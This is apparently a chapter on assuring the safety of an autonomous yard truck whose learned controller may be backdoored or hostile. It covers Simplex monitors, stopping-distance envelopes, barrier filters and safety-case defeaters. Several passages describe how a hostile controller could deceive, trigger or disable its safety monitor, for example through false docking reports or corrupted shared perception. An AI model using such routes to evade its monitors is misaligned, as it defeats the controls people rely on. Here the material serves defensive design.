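Four other kinds of evidence concern where the software came from, what it contains, and whether the controller is running it. A build turns source code into the file a machine runs. The table lists signed and reproducible builds separately because they show different things.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
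| Signed build | The holder of the signing key approved this exact file, and nobody has altered it since | A malicious supplier; an insider or intruder who can use the key or change the file before signing |
| Reproducible build: several parties compile the same source code and compare the results | The file matches the source code, with nothing added by one party's build machine | A supplier or insider who puts malicious logic in the source; attacks in service |
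| Code review, by people or tools | The reviewers did not find the problems they looked for | Well-disguised logic from a supplier or insider; attacks in service through flaws they missed |
| Formal verification: a mathematical proof about the code | The code meets its written specification for every possible input, including triggers | Anything the specification omits; an insider, supplier or outsider who replaces the code or alters the hardware |
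| Attestation: a protected chip signs a record of the software that the device loaded | The controller started with the approved software | A supplier or insider who corrupted the approved version; an outsider who takes over the program after it starts |

Together, these measures make an attack considerably harder, because an outsider who can't install different software unnoticed has to find a flaw in the approved program and exploit it while it runs. Reproducible builds can also expose a compromised build system. In 2020 SolarWinds, an American software company, sent its customers signed updates containing a backdoor because intruders had got into its build system. An independent build from clean source code would have produced a different file.

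The Volkswagen software would have passed most of these checks. Contag and colleagues obtained many of their copies from the company's own portal for repair shops. A signature, an independent build and an attestation report would all have confirmed that the cars were running the software the manufacturer intended. The same applies whenever the supplier is the attacker.

For a learned controller, the equivalent of a reproducible build is proof that training ran as agreed. The 2022 backdoor theorem shows why this proof is not enough if the trainer also chose the random numbers. The buyer could supply those numbers, or several parties could generate them jointly. Either approach helps only if the supplier provides just computing power, because if the supplier also designs the training, the buyer has no independently agreed procedure to check against.

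Formal verification is the only entry in the table that deals with the 32-bit trigger directly, because a proof covers all 4.3 billion values at once. Its weakness is that it needs a precise specification. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) reviewed proof methods for autonomous vehicles and found them unsuitable for perception, because nobody can state precisely what a vision system should do. Some methods prove instead that small changes to one image will not alter the answer. Such proofs don't cover images nobody has checked, or larger changes such as an attacker covering a stop sign. Faster proof tools do not solve this problem, because they still need a mathematical definition of which images contain a person. Proofs are much more useful for a small safety monitor with a short specification.

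The same team ran code-analysis tools on YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program. They found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero, and missing checks that could let the program load incorrect but plausible weights. These findings are useful, but they concern the code around the network. A program with none of these errors can still have a backdoor in its weights.

### How much weight this evidence can bear

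The yearly chance of an accident caused by a compromised controller is the yearly chance of a compromise multiplied by the chance that a compromise leads to an accident. If better builds, reviews and attestation cut the yearly chance of a compromise from one in 10 to one in 100 (invented figures), the risk of such an accident also falls tenfold, which is worthwhile. But these measures don't change the chance that a compromise leads to an accident, which may be close to 1 without other safeguards because the attacker chooses when to act.

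Even the first factor is hard to defend as a number, because nobody can randomly sample future attackers. The same number can also describe very different patterns of compromise. One in 100 might mean that one truck in a fleet of 100 is compromised each year, or that one malicious update reaches all 100 trucks on the same night once in a century.

Evidence about the controller can therefore support a claim that compromise is unlikely, but not a claim that a compromised truck will still stop before it reaches a worker. The second claim assumes that an attacker has already got past the tests, reviews and signatures.

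## How is a safety argument built that gives the controller no credit?

To show that a compromised truck will still stop before it reaches a worker, the yard needs an argument that holds whatever software the main controller is running. The argument has to rest on the truck's physical limits, the monitor and the brakes.

A backup controller is a simple, well-verified controller that takes over when the monitor intervenes. On the truck, it only applies the brakes. The safety envelope is the set of states from which the backup controller can still keep the system safe. A truck creeping along 20 m from a parked trailer is well inside the envelope, but a truck at full speed 2 m away is outside it because braking can no longer prevent the collision.

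### The six premises

A first draft of the case for the truck might run as follows.

**Claim.** While the truck is in the yard, no sequence of commands from the main controller can make it injure anyone beyond the minor harm that the yard has accepted.

1. **Hazards.** The truck can injure somebody only by getting too close to a person or object ahead to stop in time, whatever the controller commands.
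2. **Envelope.** From every state inside the safety envelope, full braking stops the truck short of whatever is ahead.
3. **Monitor.** The monitor detects that the truck is about to leave the envelope, and triggers the brakes soon enough to keep it inside.
4. **Separation.** The main controller can neither disable nor deceive the monitor.
5. **Safe state.** Braking brings the truck to a standstill, where it causes no harm until somebody releases it.
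6. **Residual harm.** The controller can still do some damage inside the envelope, for example by braking sharply or blocking a lane, but the yard and its regulator accept that harm.

The controller can't interfere with the monitor, so the monitor keeps the truck inside the envelope whatever commands the controller sends. Inside the envelope, the truck can always stop short of whatever is ahead, so the only hazard on the list never occurs. In this argument, the controller is only a source of commands and something that might have a connection to the monitor, so the quality of its software doesn't matter. However, all six premises have to be true, and an attacker needs to find only one that is false.

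Evidence for the hazards premise can come from an STPA-Sec analysis like the one for the truck, or from a security-informed Hazop. In a Hazop, a team takes each output of a system and asks what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. The security version adds deliberate causes to the analysis and people who know about attacks to the team. The University of York's *General guidance* describes applying one to the design of an autonomous test vehicle. No such study can prove that its list of hazards is complete, and the draft's list is plainly too short. A worker who is disconnecting a trailer stands behind the cab, where a forward-facing scanner can't detect them. On a sharp turn, the trailer cuts across the inside of the bend and can crush the worker. Cars have a similar problem. Bloomfield and Rushby report tests in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end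 collisions, but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

The envelope premise needs support from a calculation and from brake tests with a full load and hot, worn brakes, preferably done by someone other than the truck's supplier. At 5 m/s, the truck's figures for acceleration, braking and delay give a worst-case stopping distance of about 6.4 m. That distance is enough only if whatever is ahead stays still. Someone walking towards the truck at 1.5 m/s covers about 3 m in the 2.1 seconds it takes to stop, and someone who steps out from between two parked trailers may be less than 6 m away when they appear. An attacker with access to the truck's cameras can wait for such a moment.

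The main evidence for the monitor premise is a proof that the monitor's software responds correctly to the distances it receives. The proof can't show that the scanner detects every object. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues, 2022) warns that some sensors, such as lidar, can't detect translucent walls or doors. In the yard, the scanner might miss a forklift's raised forks because they are above its beam.

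Wiring inspections, separate maintenance tools and separate suppliers all support the separation premise. The case must also state which attackers it covers. For devices in nuclear plants, Bloomfield and colleagues grade attackers from A to E. Level A attackers have no access to the system. Level B includes an engineer who can plug in a maintenance console without permission. Level E attackers are experts who can build equipment for the attack, coordinate several attacks and influence expert insiders. A monitor with no network connection may be safe from level A attackers but not from those at level B.

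Deceiving the monitor is harder to rule out than disabling it, because the attacker may not need to touch the monitor. If the scanner works badly in low sun, a hostile controller can steer the truck towards the sun. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of learned control in mobile phone networks, the strongest earlier guarantee for an imperfect monitor assumes random errors at measured rates. The study found no earlier treatment of an attacker who corrupts the monitor's inputs in this kind of design, so for now an assessor can't settle this defeater by citing a general theorem.

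The safe-state premise needs brake tests from full speed and a demonstration that the brakes stay on when power or signals fail. It also depends on where the truck stops. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the City of San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services. A truck stopped across the yard's fire gate could also get in their way.

How much residual harm is acceptable is partly a matter of judgement. Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists, and they leave finding one to others. The main defeater is that people usually accept minor harm because they expect it to be rare. A yard might tolerate one emergency stop a month that throws a load against the trailer wall, but an attacker can cause one every few minutes.

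### Guarding a component or assuring it

The draft takes no credit for the main controller, which puts it at one end of a spectrum that Bloomfield and Rushby describe. They call this end the dependability perspective, in which engineers guard a learned component with simpler ones that they can assure by conventional means. Engineers developed a very similar approach years earlier for off-the-shelf software and software of uncertain origin. The trustworthiness perspective, at the other end, claims assurance for the learned component itself, based on careful training, testing, analysis and restrictions. Many cases fall in between and take partial credit for the component.

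The argument for the dependability view is that neither testing nor analysis can support a strong claim about a large trained network, whereas a small guard is easy to test and understand. However, the guard adds complexity, can itself fail, and works only if somebody can define an unsafe state precisely enough to check for it.

That last condition is the best argument for the trustworthiness view, because on a public road a simple guard can detect little except obstructions. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car whose main system recognises a cardboard box ahead and prepares to drive over it. The emergency backup detects only an unclassified obstruction and brakes hard. A more sophisticated component could detect real dangers earlier and respond less abruptly. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both views, but they criticise work on trustworthiness because it often fails to assess realistically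 what harms are possible and how much confidence is needed that they won't occur.

Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" are the most ambitious attempts to assure the component. They typically combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe in it, and a verifier that proves the system's behaviour meets the specification. If this worked, engineers could give a learned component the kind of guarantee they now obtain only for small programs. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the proposals speculative.

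Their judgement is reasonable for a car in city traffic, because someone would have to write a correct model of the street and everyone in it. In the yard, a model containing only distance, speed and braking fits on a page. The easiest property to prove with that model is that a simple component can always stop the truck, whatever the learned component commands. In such a narrow setting, guaranteed safe AI and the dependability view lead to much the same design.

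The case for a separate guard is even stronger if the controller may be hostile, because the guard still works after an attacker has replaced the controller's software.

### Guards with and without learned perception

A guard needs some picture of the surroundings to check an action against, so Bloomfield and Rushby divide guarded systems by where that picture comes from. In an assuredly guarded system, the guard uses no machine learning for perception or action. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. Conventional navigation equipment can locate the aircraft, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back.

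In an unassuredly guarded system, the guard relies on learned perception. A self-driving car might have a well-verified program that checks every manoeuvre against the positions of other road users. If a neural network supplies those positions and misses a pedestrian, the program can approve a manoeuvre that hits them.

Learned perception can fail even when the sensors work. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona hit and killed a woman walking a bicycle, 5.6 seconds after first detecting her. Its software kept changing how it classified her, including as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, so it never correctly predicted her path. The truck's monitor avoids this problem because it stops for any object.

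Designers can sometimes choose which kind of system they have. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own isolated track so that it doesn't need sophisticated perception. The freight yard's fence has a similar effect.

### Which architectures are assurable?

Bloomfield and Rushby set out eight arrangements of these parts. In most of them, learned perception builds a model of the surroundings, and a learned component uses the model to choose actions. An action guard checks those actions against a model built by learned perception. A backup guard, like the truck's monitor, is a conventional device that needs no learned perception.

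They focus on AI components that fail through unreliability, and in a footnote they group security with dependability for their purposes. The last column of the table extends their analysis to the case where an attacker has taken over both the main controller and its perception.

| Architecture | Verdict for unreliable AI | With a hostile controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No guard | Not assured | No protection |
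| 2. Backup guard | Assurable where crude interventions are acceptable | Still assurable if the guard is separate |
| 3. Action guard that shares the controller's model | Not assurable, because the model may be wrong | No protection, because the attacker can write the model |
| 4. Backup guard and the action guard from 3 | Assurable through the backup guard, which has to act less often | No better than 2 |
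| 5. Action guard with its own learned perception and model | Not assurable | Some protection if the second perception system is separate, but still not assurable |
| 6. Action guard with one model built by two different perception systems | Weakly assurable | Little or none, because the attacker can corrupt the shared model |
| 7. Backup guard and the arrangement in 6 | Assured through the backup guard, which has to act less often than in 4 | No better than 2 |
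| 8. As 7, with several backup guards and a detector that picks one to suit the conditions | Assured if the detector is | Still assurable if the attacker can't influence the detector |

Every arrangement that receives an assured verdict has a backup guard. The verdict holds even if the controller is hostile, because it does not depend on how well the controller behaves. It does depend on two conditions that are easy to overlook when unreliability is the only concern. The guard must have final control over every route to the motor and brakes, and the controller must not be able to send anything that changes the guard.

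The extra layers lose their benefits if the controller is hostile. In architectures 4 and 7, the action guard makes emergency interventions rare enough to tolerate. Nuclear plants similarly use a limitation system, which steps in before the shutdown system has to. This works when dangerous situations arise by accident. But a hostile controller can feed the action guard a false model and trigger the backup guard at will, so the designer no longer controls the number of demands on it.

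A compromised controller weakens arguments from diversity most. In a report on argument templates for the consultancy Adelard, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) give an example of five independent sensors that each detect 90% of the objects present. A majority vote among them detects 99.1%. If an attacker controls two of the sensors and makes them miss everything, the other three must all detect the object, which happens 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time. An attacker who controls three of the five decides the vote. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that diverse systems fail independently, even without an attacker.

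A hostile controller also reverses the ranking of architectures 5 and 6. Bloomfield and Rushby rate the shared model higher because two perception systems contribute to it. If an attacker controls one of those systems, sharing becomes a weakness, and a guard with its own model is safer. Neither arrangement is good enough for the truck, because an attacker could still poison the training data or use a sticker that a learned guard misreads.

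### What the published templates provide

Engineers usually build a safety case from a template, which is a reusable argument with blanks for the details of the system.

The Adelard report, written for Britain's defence laboratory Dstl, contains a template for a monitor that watches a learned sensor. The template rests on three claims: the sensor performs as stated, the guards detect when it leaves its permitted region, and a recovery action brings the system back. A further claim must justify why these three are enough. The guards can monitor the network's behaviour, its internal health, or the environment for conditions the network handles badly.

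Only some of these guards are usable for the truck. A hostile controller can falsify the internal signals that a health guard reads. A behaviour guard works if it measures what the truck actually does, and an environment guard works if it has its own sensors. Bloomfield and colleagues also require an analysis of whether sensor and guard could fail from a common cause, such as a shared input data stream, and they keep machine learning out of the guards. These requirements cover much of the separation premise. But they list a missing or unsuitable threat model among the defeaters outside the template's scope, so its users have to supply one.

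The York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues covers the whole autonomous system. It splits the top claim into one about operation inside the conditions the designers intended and one about operation outside them. To support the first, the writer has to show that the list of hazardous scenarios is complete and that a "safe operating concept", a specification of safe behaviour, deals with each scenario. These steps closely match the hazards and envelope premises.

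The claim about operation outside the intended conditions addresses a hazard that the draft truck case omits because its claim covers only the area inside the fence. An attacker could drive the truck through an open gate onto a public road, where stopping for every object may itself cause a crash. Either the yard needs a gate that the truck can't pass, or the argument needs another premise.

The York pattern needs one change for a hostile controller. Hawkins and colleagues describe a hazardous scenario as an operating situation, a state of the environment and a decision by the system. If the controller is hostile, the analyst must consider every command it can physically send, such as full power with the trailer half disconnected, and not only the decisions it might plausibly make, which an analyst would naturally consider. The top-level York pattern has no claim about an attacker.

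In March 2025, a Safety-Critical Systems Club working group published *Security Informed Safety*, guidance on joining safety and security arguments. According to its abstract, little guidance existed on how to structure a joint case. The document extends a code of practice from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body. Vankeirsbilck's *Co assuring Security and Safety during software Development* lists some of the code's 15 shared principles. One requires safety and security assessments to inform each other, and another calls for architectures that are resilient to both faults and attack.

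The guidance organises the work with the Safety-Security Assurance Framework, which Johnson (2020) developed in the doctoral thesis *Assuring Safety and Security*. Under this framework, safety and security engineers keep separate methods and arguments, and exchange specified information at agreed synchronisation points. One argument covers the risks that arise where the disciplines interact, and another covers confidence in the process, including who is responsible for what.

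In the yard, a security engineer might find that one laptop configures both the controller and the monitor. A security report could rate this as a moderate finding about a shared tool, but in the safety case it defeats the premise that the controller and monitor are separate, so the claim is no longer supported. At a synchronisation point, the security engineer must pass the finding on and the safety engineer must reopen the case.

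Johnson's own partial evaluation found that the framework had "some utility" in linking the two domains and identifying organisational gaps. According to the club's page on its *Security Informed Safety Working Group*, the group was still writing guidance in summer 2025 on evaluating risk where safety and security meet, including how to trade one kind of risk against the other. The published document can help the yard organise a joint case, but the yard still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

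### Testing the truck case against known defeaters

The draft's several defeaters came from thinking about one premise at a time. A reviewer can search more systematically with a list drawn from other people's cases. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) searched two decades of literature. They found six safety arguments, in ten papers, that included defeaters, and sorted those defeaters into seven categories. The table applies each category to the truck.

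| Category | A defeater for the truck | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | "Nobody has found a link between the controller and the monitor, so there is none" | Separation |
| Context | A technician leaves the monitor in maintenance mode | Monitor |
| Validity of evidence | The brake tests used a dry surface and new brakes | Envelope |
| Requirements | The specification covers objects ahead, but not a trailer swinging on a bend | Hazards |
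| Structure | The controller's brake line and the monitor's act on the same brakes, which the controller can overheat | Envelope and safe state |
| Adversary | One supplier builds the controller and the monitor, and plants the same malicious logic in both | Separation |
| Uncertainty | The truck can cause harm in a way that nobody has thought of | Hazards |

Identifying the shared brakes is especially useful because the monitor's separate brake line makes it look independent and would pass a wiring inspection. The yard could answer this defeater by giving the monitor its own brake temperature sensor and stopping the truck before the brakes overheat.

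Gohar and colleagues give adversaries a single category with one type of defeater, malicious intent, illustrated by the jamming of a drone's radio link. This is too narrow for a case about a hostile controller, because an attacker can also cause the defeaters in other rows. An insider can leave the monitor in maintenance mode on purpose, and a supplier can choose an easy surface for the brake tests. A reviewer should therefore go through the table twice, first to look for accidents and then to ask who could cause each problem deliberately. Gohar and colleagues warn that fixed categories may limit reviewers' creativity. Their sample was also small, so a case that passes all seven may still have a defeater of another kind.

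Some defeaters arise only after the truck enters service. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, propose writing these into the case beforehand, together with the evidence that would show each one has arisen. In their example of a self-driving vehicle, one claim is that the test platform represents the real vehicle, and a report of a later change to the vehicle would count against that claim. In the yard, a work order for new brake pads would count against the envelope premise until somebody repeats the brake tests.

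The hazards premise needs the most repair. The yard has to add the worker behind the cab and the swinging trailer to its list of hazards, and the forward scanner can't deal with either. The yard could forbid anyone to walk beside a lane while the truck is moving. It could also require the worker to cut power to the motor by removing a key before disconnecting a trailer. The rule and the key would become part of the trusted base, so a reviewer would have to find out whether people follow the rule and who else has a copy of the key.

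## How can a safety monitor hold a hostile controller within limits?

The truck's safety case depends on a monitor that brakes in time whatever the main controller commands. Control engineers have built such monitors for decades, originally to protect machines from mistakes in new software. An attacker differs from a software mistake mainly in being able to choose the worst moment, so the same design can protect against both if its switching rule allows for a failure at that moment.

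### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) credits to the computer scientist Lui Sha, one of the paper's co-authors. It combines a main controller, a backup controller and a safety monitor, all of which the truck already has. At regular intervals, the monitor applies a switching rule that determines which controller drives the machine.

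*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers first used Simplex to safely test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while the system was running. Nobody can list the bugs in a newly written program, so the switching rule had to work for any bug.

As a result, engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof when they change the main controller, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. The yard could retrain the truck's driving network every week without redoing the proof about the monitor.

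The main controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicted an impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system used the aircraft's flight path and a terrain map, so it didn't need to detect that the pilot was unconscious.

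The F-16 system has exceptions that would be dangerous with a hostile controller. The pilot can turn it off, and it does not intervene during landings, during aerial refuelling or when a supporting subsystem has failed. These exceptions make sense if the pilot is trustworthy. If the truck's monitor had a similar exception for docking, and the main controller could trigger it by reporting that the truck was docking, an attacker could turn off the protection with a false report.

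### The safety envelope and the switching rule

Mathematically, the safety envelope is what Hobbs and colleagues call an invariant set, meaning that a system that starts inside it stays inside while the backup controller is in charge. The envelope therefore depends on the backup controller as well as on the surroundings. For example, worn brakes shrink the truck's envelope even if nothing in the yard has moved.

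To guard against a hostile main controller, the monitor leaves it in charge at each check only if every state the system could reach before the next check, under any command, lies inside the envelope. Otherwise the backup controller takes over at once.

If the truck starts inside the envelope, this rule keeps it there. When a check passes, the truck will still be inside at the next check, whatever the controller commands in the meantime. When a check fails, the backup controller takes over while the truck is inside and can keep it there. The same reasoning applies at every later check.

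In many published designs, the monitor uses a less demanding rule. It predicts the next state from the main controller's proposed command and blocks the command if that state is outside the envelope. This works if every command has to pass through the monitor, because the monitor then checks what the actuators will receive. But the truck's monitor has only a scanner and a brake line. It doesn't receive the motor commands, and a hostile controller could misreport them, so the monitor has to allow for everything the motor can do.

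### The truck's stopping distance

On a straight lane, the worst command is full power, because it produces both the highest speed and the smallest remaining gap. The monitor can guard against every possible command by preparing for that one.

Let v be the truck's speed when the monitor checks, a its greatest acceleration (2 m/s²), b its weakest braking (3 m/s²) and t the delay (0.25 s). The distance the truck needs is

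v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / 2b

The first two terms are the distance covered during the delay, and the last is the braking distance from the speed reached by then. The table applies the formula to a truck travelling at 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h.

| Assumption | Distance during the delay | Speed when the brakes take hold | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes act at once | 0 m | 6.0 m/s | 6.0 m | 6.0 m |
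| 0.25 s delay at constant speed | 1.5 m | 6.0 m/s | 6.0 m | 7.5 m |
| 0.25 s delay at full power | 1.56 m | 6.5 m/s | 7.04 m | 8.6 m |

Assuming that the controller is hostile adds the last 1.1 m. Nearly all of it comes from the extra 0.5 m/s at the start of braking, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If the monitor allowed only 7.5 m and the controller commanded full power during the delay, the truck would hit the object at about 2.6 m/s.

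Driving more slowly can also compensate for a hostile controller. Where the scanner sees only 7.5 m ahead, a truck with a trusted controller could travel at 6 m/s, but one with a hostile controller has to stay below about 5.5 m/s. At 6 m/s, halving the motor's acceleration would cut the total stopping distance with a hostile controller from 8.6 m to 8.0 m, and halving the monitor's reaction time would cut it to 7.3 m.

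The 0.25 s has to include the time to process the scan and the response of the brakes. It also has to include the wait for the next check, because a danger can arise just after one. If an engineer measures only the time from the brake signal to the first braking force, the calculated distance will be too short.

### Computing the envelope in advance or at each step

The stopping-distance formula is an envelope computed beforehand. At each check, the truck's monitor only has to put the measured speed into the formula and compare the result with the measured gap. A reviewer can check the whole rule on paper.

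Few machines are this simple. When the state has many variables, such as the position, speed and tilt of a drone in three dimensions, Hobbs and colleagues warn that calculating the envelope may become intractable. Methods that produce an answer may find an envelope much smaller than the true one, so the backup controller takes over more often than it needs to.

At each check, a monitor can instead simulate where the machine would go if the backup controller took over. It leaves the main controller in charge only if that path breaks no limit and ends somewhere the machine can safely remain. A road vehicle can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, for example in a holding circle. The F-16 system works this way, using a fixed recovery manoeuvre that engineers checked in advance.

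Simulation works better when the surroundings change, because the monitor can start from the latest measurements. However, the forecast becomes less accurate the further ahead it goes. The monitor also computes the path only at separate instants, so the machine could break a limit between them unless the designer adds a margin. Engineers can combine the two approaches by working out a set of safe end points in advance. The larger this set is, the shorter the simulation has to be.

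Nesti and colleagues warn that predicting every state a system could reach may take more memory and processing than a small onboard computer has. An attacker could steer the system towards situations where the prediction takes longest, so the monitor has to treat a late answer as a failed check. The truck's formula takes the same short time in every situation, which is another reason to prefer it.

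### Switching to the backup or correcting the command

Switching is a blunt way to intervene, because the truck either follows its main controller's commands or brakes as hard as it can. A monitor that returns control as soon as the danger has passed can also alternate rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out the machinery and jolts the load.

The alternative is to let the main controller continue and change its command by the smallest amount that keeps the machine safe. To do this, engineers describe how the machine's state changes with the equation ẋ = f(x) + g(x)·u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. A filter then replaces each unsafe command with the closest one that satisfies the barrier condition:

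∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)·u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

- **x** is the state of the machine. For the truck, it consists of the gap to the object ahead and the speed.
- **u** is the command, which for the truck is an acceleration between −3 and 2 m/s².
- **f(x)** describes how the state changes when the command is zero, and **g(x)** describes what the command adds.
- **h(x)** measures how far inside the envelope the state is. It is positive inside, zero on the boundary and negative outside.
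- **∇h(x)** is the gradient of h, which gives the change in h for a small change in each part of the state. The first two terms of the condition add up to the rate at which h changes.
- **α** is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The designer chooses it to set how quickly the machine may approach the boundary.

The condition permits h to fall quickly when the machine is far inside the envelope, because α(h(x)) is large there. On the boundary, α(h(x)) is zero, so h cannot fall and the machine cannot cross.

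If we ignore the 0.25 s delay, the truck's h is the gap d minus the braking distance, or h = d − v²/6. Its rate of change is −v − v·u/3. If the designer lets h fall at a rate of at most its current value per second, the condition becomes u ≤ 3·(h/v − 1). The table shows what happens at 6 m/s if a hostile controller demands full power.

| Gap ahead | h | Acceleration demanded | Acceleration allowed |
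|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m | 12 m | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 12 m | 6 m | 2 m/s² | 0 |
| 9 m | 3 m | 2 m/s² | −1.5 m/s² |
| 6 m | 0 | 2 m/s² | −3 m/s² |

Full braking satisfies the condition everywhere in the envelope, so the filter always has at least one safe command. The designer has to prove for each machine that such a command always exists. A machine with several limits may have no command that satisfies all of them. For example, a truck may be unable to stop for the object ahead without being hit from behind.

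Hobbs and colleagues simulated both kinds of intervention, each once with a precomputed envelope and once with simulated trajectories. The vehicle headed for a wall while its main controller demanded full acceleration throughout, a crude imitation of a hostile controller. All four versions confined the vehicle to roughly the same region. The filters were slightly more cautious and intervened more gradually.

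For the truck, switching is the better choice. A filter would have to intercept the motor commands, which would add hardware and software to the trusted base. It would also leave the attacker in control up to the edge of the envelope, where a small error in the calculations matters most. A latched switch keeps the backup controller in charge until a release condition is met, such as a reset by a supervisor, so the attacker can cause only one emergency stop before someone has to come and look at the truck.

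### What the protection costs in performance

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) measured how much a Simplex design can slow a machine down. They simulated a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its planned path on a pavement. They trained one neural network controller fully and stopped training another early so that it would drive unsafely. The backup controller steered towards a point on the path 1 m ahead and drove at no more than 0.5 m/s.

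The team ran 480 simulations, covering eight controllers on two tracks. The table gives the results for the track with sharp corners.

| Controller | Largest distance from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Badly trained network alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Badly trained network with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Fully trained network alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fully trained network with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
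| Backup controller alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

Simplex kept both networks within the limit, but neither was noticeably faster than the backup controller alone. One reason is that the backup controller kept control for at least 12.45 seconds after each takeover, the longest recovery time in the team's earlier simulations. The team's cautious estimate of the envelope also caused early takeovers. On a gently curving track, the fully trained network averaged 0.543 m/s with Simplex and 0.544 m/s without it, so a good controller loses almost no speed until it approaches a limit. In the yard, the main controller could plan routes and speeds that stay well inside the envelope, and the monitor would rarely have to act unless somebody had compromised that controller.

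Bansal and colleagues tried to make the monitor interfere less by letting it use some of the main controller's information. In their simulated car, they made the main controller drive as if an obstacle were not there by recording the driving network's commands on an empty road and replaying them with the obstacle in place. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, detects obstacles with lidar (a laser scanner) and brakes for any that are close, including those in a neighbouring lane. The new design, Synergistic Simplex, also takes the lane boundaries from the driving network. It still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but for one in the next lane it only releases the throttle.

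Each design ran ten times in each of two situations. With an obstacle in the car's lane, the network alone collided every time. Both Simplex designs stopped safely every time but never finished the route. With an obstacle in the next lane, none of the designs collided. Perception Simplex finished the route in one of its ten runs, and Synergistic Simplex in seven.

Bansal and colleagues prove that using lane information does not weaken the earlier guarantee as long as that information is correct. They assume that lane detection works, as they do for the brakes, because safe driving needs both anyway. This is a fair assumption if faults are accidental and only obstacle detection fails. But a hostile controller can falsify obstacle and lane detection at once, by driving towards a person and reporting that the person is in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues also find that when both functions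 fail together, the new design can be riskier than the old one, although neither guarantees safety in that case. The truck's monitor should not use this kind of information.

Information can flow more safely from the safety layer to the planner. In a separate simulation, the safety layer reported obstacles the planner had missed, and the planner could propose another route. With this feedback, the car finished the route in 29 of 39 runs. The safety layer checks every new proposal and overrides it if it is unsafe, so a hostile planner gains nothing by sending false information. The designer only has to ensure that waiting for a new proposal never delays braking beyond the last safe moment.

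### When the model of the machine is wrong

The proof that the truck stays inside its envelope applies to a mathematical model, which a real truck never matches exactly. In the 2025 delivery-robot simulations, Jäger and colleagues predicted that the robot would stray no more than 0.681 m from its path, but with the badly trained network and Simplex it strayed 0.936 m. They based the prediction on about 1.2 million simulations of the backup controller on random paths, none of which had corners as sharp as those on the test track. An attacker who could choose the route would look for such corners.

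The same team's switching rule was close to what a hostile controller requires. The team shrank the envelope by 0.05 m, the furthest the robot could travel between checks, instead of predicting the effect of each command. This margin covers any speed the network might command, but not the change in heading, which could reach about 1.4 degrees between checks and also affects whether the backup controller can recover.

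*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) later compared the same guarantee in theory, in a detailed simulation and on a real delivery robot. The robot had two backup controllers, a slower one that could recover from more states and a faster one. The monitor could start a recovery with the slower controller and switch to the faster one as the robot neared the path. In most of the tests, the main controller's steering was deliberately reversed.

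In 4,000 runs that used the same equations as the proof, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m from the path, just inside its 1 m limit. The monitor looked only one step (0.05 s) ahead. With both backup controllers available, it could let the main controller stray 0.44 m on average before taking over, a modest gain over the 0.41 m and 0.39 m it could allow with only one of them.

The guarantee then failed under more realistic conditions. The table gives the largest distance from the path on circular tracks.

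| How far ahead the monitor looked | Detailed simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The model in the proof left out wheel slip, slow actuators and limits on acceleration. Looking further ahead compensated for these omissions, but the team found how far to look by trial rather than proof. They suggest adding the missing effects to the model so that a proof can cover them. The trials also tested only one kind of fault, reversed steering. A hostile controller can change its commands from step to step in whatever way the robot handles worst, so the 0.75 s look-ahead that was enough for reversed steering may not be enough for an attacker.

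The team also tested a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person and was not deliberately faulty or hostile. In three runs on an urban track, with the monitor's look-ahead set to 0.6 s, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path, and the backup controllers stepped in about once per run for roughly a second. The monitor's calculations took 0.03 ms on average and 4.1 ms at most, out of the 50 ms available in each control cycle.

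The truck is just as sensitive to errors in its model. Suppose rain reduces its braking from 3 to 2 m/s². At 6 m/s, its stopping distance under a hostile controller then increases from 8.6 to 12.1 m. A monitor that still used the old braking figure would let the truck hit an object at about 3.8 m/s. The braking error adds 3.5 m to the stopping distance, more than three times the distance added by assuming the controller is hostile.

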